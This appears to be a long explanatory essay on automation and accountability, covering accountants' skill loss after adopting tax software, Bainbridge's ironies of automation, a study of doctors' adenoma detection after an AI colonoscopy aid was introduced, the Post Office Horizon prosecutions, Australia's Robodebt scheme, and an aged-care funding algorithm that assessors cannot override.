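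Some months later, the tax authority and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the accounting and tax figures. FAMSyst had done this automatically, and Amy said the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. When the head of the unit asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. AccComp had to call in consultants from the vendor whose program it had just dropped. By the time they had traced the differences and corrected the reports, a client had asked how it could trust the firm's figures. One accountant said the consultants' work saved the firm from sanctions.

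The accountants asked for the automation back. Managers at first refused, saying accountants should have this knowledge themselves. So the accountants studied tax law, worked out FAMSyst's methods from old client files and wrote manuals. The firm ran workshops and made training compulsory. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and AccComp tried again to automate some of the repetitive steps. Staff who have lost the skill to check software, and not just stopped using it, must rebuild it through practice before they can start checking again.

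The study is limited because only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and they described events from memory. Nobody had measured their skill before or after. Amy and Mary had joined the department at about the time FAMSyst arrived, so they had probably never learned some of what they lacked in 2015. The researchers count this as skill erosion too, but it needs a different remedy because refresher courses don't help people who never knew the material. The researchers also didn't compare the firm with others that used similar software and kept their skills.

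The accountants failed at doing the work themselves. No one reported any errors by FAMSyst, so the case doesn't show staff missing them. But it is hard to see how people who sent off reports unread, and did not know one of the steps behind them, would have caught an error.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Forty years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why to expect this. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are monitoring the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

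Taking over requires practice, which automation removes. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may be a beginner again. If they overshoot, they have to work out whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Because people usually take over when the process is already behaving abnormally, they need more skill than usual.

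Knowledge fades in a similar way. According to Bainbridge, people more easily recall what they use often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. People do not retain classroom teaching without practice, which may be partly why Amy stopped listening. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations would lack those skills. At AccComp, Sue had learned the work before FAMSyst, but Amy and Mary had not.

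Watching the computer is no easier, because Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The difficulty is deeper when an institution installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. The person supervising it cannot follow every step in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked how human judgement could be good enough to approve the decisions if it wasn't good enough to make them, and she called the supervisor's job "an impossible task".

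AccComp's accountants had the time and the data to check FAMSyst, but they lacked the knowledge. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, while an accountant can spend an afternoon recalculating a depreciation figure in a spreadsheet. Bainbridge's remedies for lost knowledge can also apply to accounting. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. Managers at a firm like AccComp have the opposite incentive, because the cost of training becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

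### A test in four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measures how much people's performance declines, which the AccComp interviews and Bainbridge's argument do not. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

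At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. They were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so researchers could compare examinations from the roughly three months before it arrived with those done on "off" days in the three months after. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

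| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without the software fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?*

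The last row of the table matters for evaluating such software. The doctors did at least as well without the software before it arrived as they did with it a few months later. A comparison limited to the period after its arrival leaves this out, so the software seems to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit found in earlier randomised trials may reflect worse performance by doctors when the software was off. An institution could also overestimate its software's benefit by comparing it with staff who have already come to rely on it.

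But the study was observational, and other things changed when the software arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues point out that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and no clinics without the software for comparison.

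The decline was uneven too. Detection fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, and by only about 1 and 4 points at the other two, based on the study's counts. Unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so some of the large falls may be chance. The fall was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, and the figure for the men is compatible with no change. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for cancer.

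Even if the software did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, and they use this to rule out an unrelated drift in performance. By the same reasoning, the doctors probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma, especially as they were still doing almost half of their examinations without the software. They may have looked less carefully because they had grown used to a program that pointed things out. In the loops from AccComp, this would be complacency reducing attentive work, before any lasting loss of skill. The distinction matters because a doctor who has stopped looking carefully could recover much faster than one who has to relearn. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without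 the software in random order.

### When losing a skill is efficient

People lose skills whenever tools improve, often without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting after typing spread and changing gears after automatic transmissions arrived. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one.

AccComp's history can even support this view. For seven years the firm produced correct reports with less work, and the trouble began only when managers removed the program. Perhaps their mistake was to replace FAMSyst without finding out what it did. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. The seven years of savings may well have outweighed the two difficult years of relearning, but nobody worked out whether they did.

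Doctors have had the same argument about colonoscopy. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up one side as "who cares if more cancer is identified" and said the other side might reply that a biased system without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. Both arguments depend on how the particular software performs. If it finds more growths than doctors ever did alone and rarely fails, patients gain even as the doctors' own skill declines. The Polish figures don't show a gain over the doctors' earlier performance, although Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software raised detection by 8.1 points.

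Letting a skill go is efficient if the institution no longer needs it for working without the software, noticing the software's errors or answering for the results. Drivers of automatic cars can forget how to change gear because they will never have to and will soon notice if the gearbox fails. AccComp still needed its accountants' skill for all three purposes. Its managers could withdraw the program at any time, as they eventually did. A mistake in depreciation could go unnoticed for years. The accountants remained legally responsible for their clients' records, though much of the knowledge needed to judge those records had moved to the vendor.

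That last condition is the most serious, because accountability includes explaining a decision. An accountant who can say only that a number came from the program cannot explain it, and a law requiring a person to review the program's results would not change that. The accountant could also be blamed for errors that only the vendor could have found.

A firm can concentrate a rare skill in a few people instead of requiring every accountant to be able to do everything by hand, though AccComp's experience with its key user suggests that one person is too few. It could also ask accountants to calculate a small random sample of cases themselves before looking at the program's answer. This would apply Bainbridge's period of manual control to office work and would also measure the program's error rate. If a firm finds even that too expensive, it could try to transfer the liability to the vendor,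 which still has the knowledge, and the vendor's price would give the firm some idea of what the skill had been worth.

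## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

Horizon, the software that kept the accounts of British Post Office branches, sometimes showed losses that had never happened. Thousands of people noticed that something was wrong, unlike AccComp's accountants, who knew too little to notice an error in their software. Many reported it, but the Post Office blamed them for the missing money.

Sub-postmasters are mostly self-employed and run local branches under contract, often alongside a shop. From 2000 to the autumn of 2013, the Post Office acted as a private prosecutor in most of the cases brought against sub-postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Public authorities prosecuted in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a statutory inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, estimated that courts across the United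 Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Thousands more had to pay for losses that did not exist. Some paid tens of pounds, while others paid so much that they went bankrupt. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. Williams could not make a finding on the cause of these deaths, but he thought a connection was a real possibility.

### How a software fault became a debt

The company that became Fujitsu's British arm supplied Horizon, and the Post Office installed it in branches between 1999 and early 2002. Horizon recorded each deposit, withdrawal and sale, and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If staff counted less cash than that, the branch had a shortfall, which could mean either that cash was missing or that Horizon's figure was wrong.

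In 2015, a sub-postmaster serving Dalmellington in Scotland entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so the sub-postmaster pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which made the branch appear to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found more than 100 similar incidents over the previous five years. Post Office staff had quickly corrected most of them one at a time, which reduced the pressure to find the common cause. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists many other faults and the years they occurred. Fujitsu's engineers could also change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, though the Post Office denied this for years.

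The contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office demanded payment for any shortfall the sub-postmaster could not explain. The High Court ruled in March 2019 that this misread the contract, because the Post Office had to show that a real loss had occurred and that the sub-postmaster was responsible for it.

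Horizon also gave sub-postmasters no way to record a dispute. They had to agree the accounts for each period before they could start the next, and from 2005 they could no longer set a disputed sum aside in a local account. A sub-postmaster who could not cover a shortfall might declare cash that was not there to be able to open the next morning. Prosecutors charged such declarations as false accounting, so a software fault could lead to the conviction of someone who had stolen nothing.

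### Convictions as evidence that Horizon worked

The Post Office was confident in Horizon, so it treated shortfalls as theft. Its accusations produced repayments and guilty pleas, which seemed to confirm that the money had been missing and that Horizon was reliable. This record made the Post Office more confident when it accused the next person. The loop is reinforcing because every link is positive.

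The evidence for the first link is strong. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard the cases of 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. The judges found that the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a certain loss and left the accused to prove otherwise. Josephine Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, had a shortfall of more than £36,000. The Post Office charged her with theft even though its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of it.

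There is also good evidence that accusations produced admissions regardless of guilt. As the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry explains, many defendants were charged with both theft and false accounting. Their lawyers would have told them that a theft conviction probably meant prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting probably did not. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Post Office dropped the theft charge on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. Sub-postmasters who escaped prosecution faced similar pressure, because the Post Office usually would not reinstate those it had suspended until they accepted liability.

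Admissions obtained in this way are weak evidence of whether the software worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of guilty defendants plead guilty, and that 70 per cent of innocent ones also do so because they fear prison. Someone who starts out thinking a defendant is 50 per cent likely to be guilty should raise that estimate after a guilty plea only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53 per cent.

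The Post Office put a lot of weight on its record in court. In June 2012 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, told a meeting of MPs that every prosecution involving Horizon had so far gone in the Post Office's favour. This was untrue. The inquiry has evidence of 50 to 60 people, possibly more, who were charged but not convicted, some well before 2012. Vennells later told the inquiry she had not known about the acquittals.

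Horizon's public court record was also misleading because it showed a case the Post Office had won but not one it had settled. In a civil dispute with Julie Wolstenholme, who had run a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, an independent expert concluded in the early 2000s that the Horizon equipment there was defective. The Post Office settled on confidential terms. In 2007 it won a public judgment against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington who could not afford a lawyer. He had to pay about £25,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in costs, and went bankrupt. The Post Office's solicitor wrote in a note that the purpose of the case was to defend Horizon and deter other sub-postmasters from making similar claims.

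Past convictions also gave the Post Office a reason not to look for faults. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, reviewed the complaints about Horizon internally and defended the system. He warned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt it, current prosecutions would have to stop and the Court of Appeal might have to reconsider earlier ones. Each new conviction therefore made it harder to admit a fault. Two months later, after a jury convicted the sub-postmaster Seema Misra, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped her case would discourage others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

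These documents show how some senior people used the record, but not how often it influenced ordinary investigators. Not everyone was deceived by it. Williams found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the system was introduced that it could show false losses, and that some Post Office employees knew or should have known about errors. Better evidence may change the minds of people who were honestly misled by a conviction rate, but people who already know about the faults and conceal them have to be made to disclose them.

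### Why complaints did not correct the system

Complaints began almost as soon as branches started using Horizon. Sub-postmasters with unexplained shortfalls could phone a helpline, and enough of these calls should have formed a balancing loop like the one in the welfare agency. But many sub-postmasters later testified that helpline staff told them nobody else had the problem. A single caller could not check this, and each call on its own looked like one person's mistake. Shame also made it harder for sub-postmasters to compare experiences. The inquiry heard that many people became isolated after conviction, and that neighbours were often hostile even to those the courts had acquitted. The neighbours' trust in the Post Office probably helped to hide the faults by making the accused less willing to speak.

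Defendants could ask for Horizon's data, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled it. Under their contract, the Post Office had to pay extra if it requested more than a set number of audit records in a year, so looking for an innocent explanation could cost it money. Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for information about faults before her trial in October 2010. By then Fujitsu had documented a fault that made some branches' receipts and payments disagree, but her defence never received the document. The judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison over a shortfall of about £74,000. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. The New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021) reports that the court criticised "egregious" failures of disclosure and investigation. Patel and Smith (2021) conclude that an institution which prosecutes privately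 must fully investigate the points a defendant raises, regardless of its own interests.

Reviews were not much more effective. Ismay later told the inquiry that managers had asked him only for the reasons to be confident in Horizon. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office then hired Second Sight, an independent firm of forensic accountants. In July 2013 the firm reported that it had so far found no system-wide problem, but described two faults that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding in public. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and ended the mediation scheme for sub-postmasters with complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

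The criminal courts dealt with defendants one at a time. A guilty plea ended the case before anyone had tested Horizon, and an acquittal cleared one person but did not require the Post Office to look for the same fault elsewhere.

### The presumption that a computer was working

Defendants also faced a rule of evidence that favoured the software. Until April 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a prosecutor to use a computer record only with proof that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then applied a common-law presumption, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that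 a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

A defendant can rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly. According to *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), from EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, a defendant who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden to whoever relies on the evidence. But the signs of a fault are usually in the supplier's logs. Without them, a defendant may be unable to raise enough doubt about the software to persuade a judge to order their disclosure.

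The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, had recommended the repeal in 1997. It argued that proving that complex systems worked properly was becoming impractical, and that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Horizon is a strong counterexample to the second argument, because an illusory shortfall looked the same as a real one.

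The practical argument is harder to dismiss, because criminal cases now routinely involve phone records, messages and camera footage. If defendants could demand proof that every device had worked, trials would take longer and some guilty people might go free on a technicality. EWI reports that the ministry wants any reform to cover only evidence that software, including AI, generates, and not evidence that a device merely captures or records. That distinction may be difficult to draw, since Horizon both recorded transactions and calculated how much cash should be in the till.

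Restoring section 69 alone might not help much. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working. After the repeal, Fujitsu employees kept using wording close to section 69's in their witness statements, so the Post Office could probably have met the old test in many cases. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, Mr Justice Fraser, who heard the sub-postmasters' civil case in the High Court, later had "very grave concerns" about the truthfulness of Fujitsu employees' evidence to earlier courts.

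A more useful reform would require the party relying on the software to hand over its list of known faults, its history of changes and a record of who could alter the data. Prosecutors already had to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office broke this rule. The presumption gives prosecutors a reason to break it, because courts accept the computer's record as long as the defence knows of no fault. If courts refused to admit the record until the prosecutor had produced these documents, withholding them would weaken the prosecution.

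Computer Weekly reports that Stephen Mason, who co-edited a textbook on electronic evidence, has campaigned to abolish the presumption. The justice minister Sarah Sackman said in January 2025 that "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives, and her ministry held a call for evidence until April that year. In September 2026 the ministry's website listed the call as closed. A call for evidence does not commit the government to any reform.

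### What broke the loop

The Post Office stopped prosecuting in 2013, six years before the High Court's judgment on Horizon. That July, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to people who had already been convicted, so it stopped adding new wrongful convictions but did little to correct the existing ones.

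In May 2009, the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, bringing together complaints that the helpline had dealt with separately. Later that year, sub-postmasters formed a campaign group, the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. By 2017, about 555 of them were suing the Post Office together, with Alan Bates as lead claimant.

As a group, the claimants could pay for experts, compare faults across branches and obtain Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. The Post Office spent more than £100 million on the litigation, according to Computer Weekly. During the trial it asked Fraser to withdraw from the case, according to the High Court judgment. In December 2019 Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. He compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.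 The Post Office's own lawyers conceded in the *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) that it had "lost on virtually every point". The claimants won a settlement of £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it.

The judgment did not clear anyone's criminal record. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred cases to the Court of Appeal, but by January 2024 courts had quashed fewer than 100 convictions. Many of those convicted had not appealed, and some wanted nothing more to do with the Post Office or the courts. Their understandable loss of trust slowed a process that depended on them to come forward.

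That month ITV broadcast a drama about the campaign, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*. It added little to what the courts had found, but millions of people learned about those findings from it. Within days the government promised legislation, and in May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. The Act quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions, without requiring individual appeals. Scotland passed its own version. Critics objected that Parliament was overruling the courts and might clear some people who had stolen. Ministers accepted that risk because case-by-case review would have taken years, and many of the convicted were old or ill.

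The Act left out people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, and cases that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had brought. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the DWP prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters, and cites complaints that its review of those cases is too slow.

### Redress and the inquiry by late 2026

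According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, more than 14,000 claimants had been paid a total of about £1,731 million by 30 September 2026, and 87 per cent of the claims received had been settled. The scheme for people with shortfalls but no convictions closed to new applications in January 2026, and the scheme for those with quashed convictions will close in July 2027. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that, from November 2026, people who accepted a fixed £75,000 for shortfalls can ask an independent assessor to review it if they think it was too low.

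The Post Office ran the shortfall scheme itself, so claimants had to depend on the organisation that had accused them. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calls the claims process slow and adversarial. In 2025 Williams recommended free legal advice for these claimants and first offers no lower than the amount an independent panel had advised. He also wanted a permanent public body to run redress schemes for people wronged by public institutions, which would spare future claimants from negotiating with the institution that had harmed them.

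Sir Wyn Williams has not yet published his findings on who knew what, and when. He wrote in July that the remaining five volumes were "some months away" and would appear together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). They had not appeared by the end of November, when police said they were focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* (Rowe) reports that police had earlier expected to have files ready for charging decisions in late 2027 or early 2028, more than 25 years after the first complaints.

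In 2019 Fraser found that the version of Horizon introduced in 2017 was relatively robust. Branches were still using a modified form of it when Williams published his first volume in 2025. Williams initially assumed that this version was more reliable than the earlier ones, but after hearing from Fujitsu and from sub-postmasters who used it, he wrote that this assumption might no longer be wholly justified.

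## Robodebt and the aged care algorithm in Australia

In the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt, the software worked as officials had designed it, but the design itself produced false debts. Horizon's false shortfalls, by contrast, came from unintended faults. From July 2015 to November 2019, Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded repayment when the figures seemed not to match. The retired judge Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence. In its *Report* (2023), she called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

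### How averaging created debts

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid unemployment and student benefits every fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings for each fortnight, and DHS reduced their payments accordingly. The tax office usually had only the total a person had earned from a job and the period the employer had given for it, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total by the number of fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one.

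Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses the job, and claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income while on benefit. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each. In round figures close to the rules of the time, the benefit is A$530 a fortnight, and recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight before it is reduced. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$100 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 therefore reduces it by A$525.

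| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on real income | None claimed | A$530 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$5 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | 13 × A$525 = A$6,825 |

This person owes nothing but receives a demand for A$6,825. DHS often added a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the bill to about A$7,500.

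Averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, because they have just lost a job or do casual or seasonal work. Some recipients had underreported their income and owed money, but an annual total could not show which ones.

### Who had to prove what

Before the scheme, a mismatch between the two records led an officer to investigate, and the officer could ask the employer for payroll records. Officers handled about 20,000 such cases a year. DHS moved the process online in 2016 and was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week.

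The letter asked the recipient to visit a website and confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If the recipient did not reply, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, the software averaged the income and calculated a debt. No officer had to examine the case first. The law required DHS to have evidence of a debt before it demanded payment. An average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so recipients had to disprove debts that DHS had never established.

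The scheme was attractive because removing the officer saved the cost of investigating. DHS passed that work to recipients, who had less access to the records than officers did and no power to make an employer produce them.

### Savings, volume and overloaded staff

The government announced the scheme in its 2015–16 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials then had to find enough debts to deliver the savings, although nobody had established how many people had been overpaid.

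Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness*, used systems thinking to explain how Robodebt began, continued and eventually lost its legitimacy. Their case study and the Royal Commission's later evidence support the existence of two reinforcing loops.

| Loop | Links |
|---|---|
| Savings | Promised savings → letters sent (+) → debts claimed (+) → apparent success (+) → promised savings (+) |
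| Overload | Letters sent → calls and disputes (+) → staff time for each dispute (−) → false debts cancelled (+) → money apparently owed (−) → apparent success (+) → letters sent (+) |

In the savings loop, each round of claimed debts made the scheme look productive, and the government extended it in later budget statements. In the overload loop, the more letters DHS sent, the less time staff had for each person who disputed one, and the more false debts went uncorrected. DHS's figures did not distinguish recipients who gave up and paid from those who had really been overpaid. As with the guilty pleas in the Horizon cases, people under pressure responded in ways that seemed to confirm the accusation.

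The evidence for the savings loop is stronger because budget papers record the promised savings. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found severe distress among staff as well as recipients, but they wrote before the Royal Commission made the departments' internal documents public. Nobody has measured how many false debts survived because staff were too busy to cancel them.

The scheme was supposed to save money, but the Royal Commission reported that it cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The Commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after DHS claimed debts from them.

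### The checks that failed

Three checks could have formed balancing loops, and people working in two of them found the central fault early.

The earliest warning came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014, before the scheme began, they advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet nevertheless gave no sign that it relied on averaging or needed a change in the law. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised DSS that the practice was unlawful. DSS left that advice in draft and the scheme continued.

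Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the tribunal, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. DHS accepted his decision in that case instead of appealing. An appeal would have risked a public ruling that applied to everyone, whereas the tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level, so other recipients were unlikely to hear about them. By accepting individual losses, DHS could keep using the same method on everyone else. The Post Office had similarly kept an expert's criticism of Horizon out of sight by settling with Julie Wolstenholme.

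The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 and reported in April. The report recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not find the scheme unlawful. Ministers and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme. A check that fails like this can do more harm than no check, because it makes the scheme look more successful, and that apparent success drives the savings loop.

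The error went uncorrected because the people who knew about it had no power to stop the scheme, and those who had that power either did not learn of the advice or did not act on it.

### What ended the scheme

Recipients had to take the question to court themselves. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, helped Madeleine Masterton sue in early 2019. DHS then withdrew her debt, which left the court with little to decide. The service brought a second case for Deanna Amato, after DHS had taken her tax refund of about A$1,700. When DHS checked her actual earnings, it found she owed A$1.48.

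In November 2019, after the government's most senior legal adviser had examined the scheme, ministers stopped claiming debts based on averages alone. Later that month, the government conceded Amato's case. In May 2020, it promised to refund what people had repaid on debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021). The judgment approved a class action settlement in which the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission's evidence had led to a new challenge, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

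The refunds were extensive because the fault was in the method. Once the government admitted that averaging did not prove a debt, it could identify everyone affected from its own records, without waiting for them to appeal. Many of the sub-postmasters had to fight for years for the same treatment.

### What the anti-corruption commission found

In July 2023 the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the federal body that investigates corrupt officials. The names were in a sealed section of its report. Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"* identifies them as five public servants and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, but began an investigation in April 2025.

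Its findings, announced in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), came out on 11 March 2026. Two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* gives the reasons:

- Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the submission to a Cabinet committee.
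- Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation.

These findings change the explanation for two of the failed checks. Pressure to deliver savings might explain why officials were reluctant to look for a legal problem, but Withnell and Wilson each went further and gave misleading information to people whose job was to examine the scheme. An Ombudsman who depends on an agency for information can be misled in this way, however good the investigators are.

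Morrison was among the four cleared. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, because the minister who presented the scheme to Cabinet could point to the departments that had advised him.

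The consequences for Withnell and Wilson were limited. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The commission can compel people to answer questions, which helped it establish what had happened, but prosecutors cannot use some of the most important answers in a criminal trial. The public findings provide a form of accountability by naming the two and explaining what they did, but they came 11 years after the Cabinet submission.

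The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations of its own. It noted that the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on how departments prepare budget measures and respond to the Ombudsman, and thought these should prevent the same kind of corruption. The proposals do not address the risk that a department may openly write a law that leaves its staff unable to correct a computer.

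### An algorithm that assessors cannot override

Australia took that risk in November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and a programme called Support at Home came into effect. The programme pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and meals so that older people can stay at home. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that about 1.1 million people use home support.

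An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another rates how urgently the person needs a place. The funding algorithm is a set of fixed rules and equations. It first scores what the person can do, then accounts for how far their needs are already met. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that make one person harder to care for than another with similar abilities.

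HelloCare (2026), a trade publication, reports that assessors had been told they could use clinical judgement to change the tool's result. Lynda Henderson, who served on a working group that helped design the tool, said the group had intended it to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. However, emails and briefing notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that in October 2025, just before the launch, officials prepared to tell assessment organisations that staff could override the tool only to recommend certain short-term services or residential care. Assessors who recommended continuing help at home had to accept the level the algorithm had chosen.

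The officials' legal reason was that the government's own rules set the criteria for each level so strictly that neither the assessor nor the official who formally made the decision could choose a different one. A person still signs the decision but has no authority to change the level, which is its most important part.

The department had evidence for the tool, but not for this use of it. A trial in 2023 collected 22,002 assessments, and the department then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry assumed that the system would at first run alongside funding assessments without directly deciding funding, and advised such a period. The consultants wrote that their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They also found that assessors had used some of the clinical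 questionnaires, including those on depression and incontinence, with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, probably because few people met the criteria for them.

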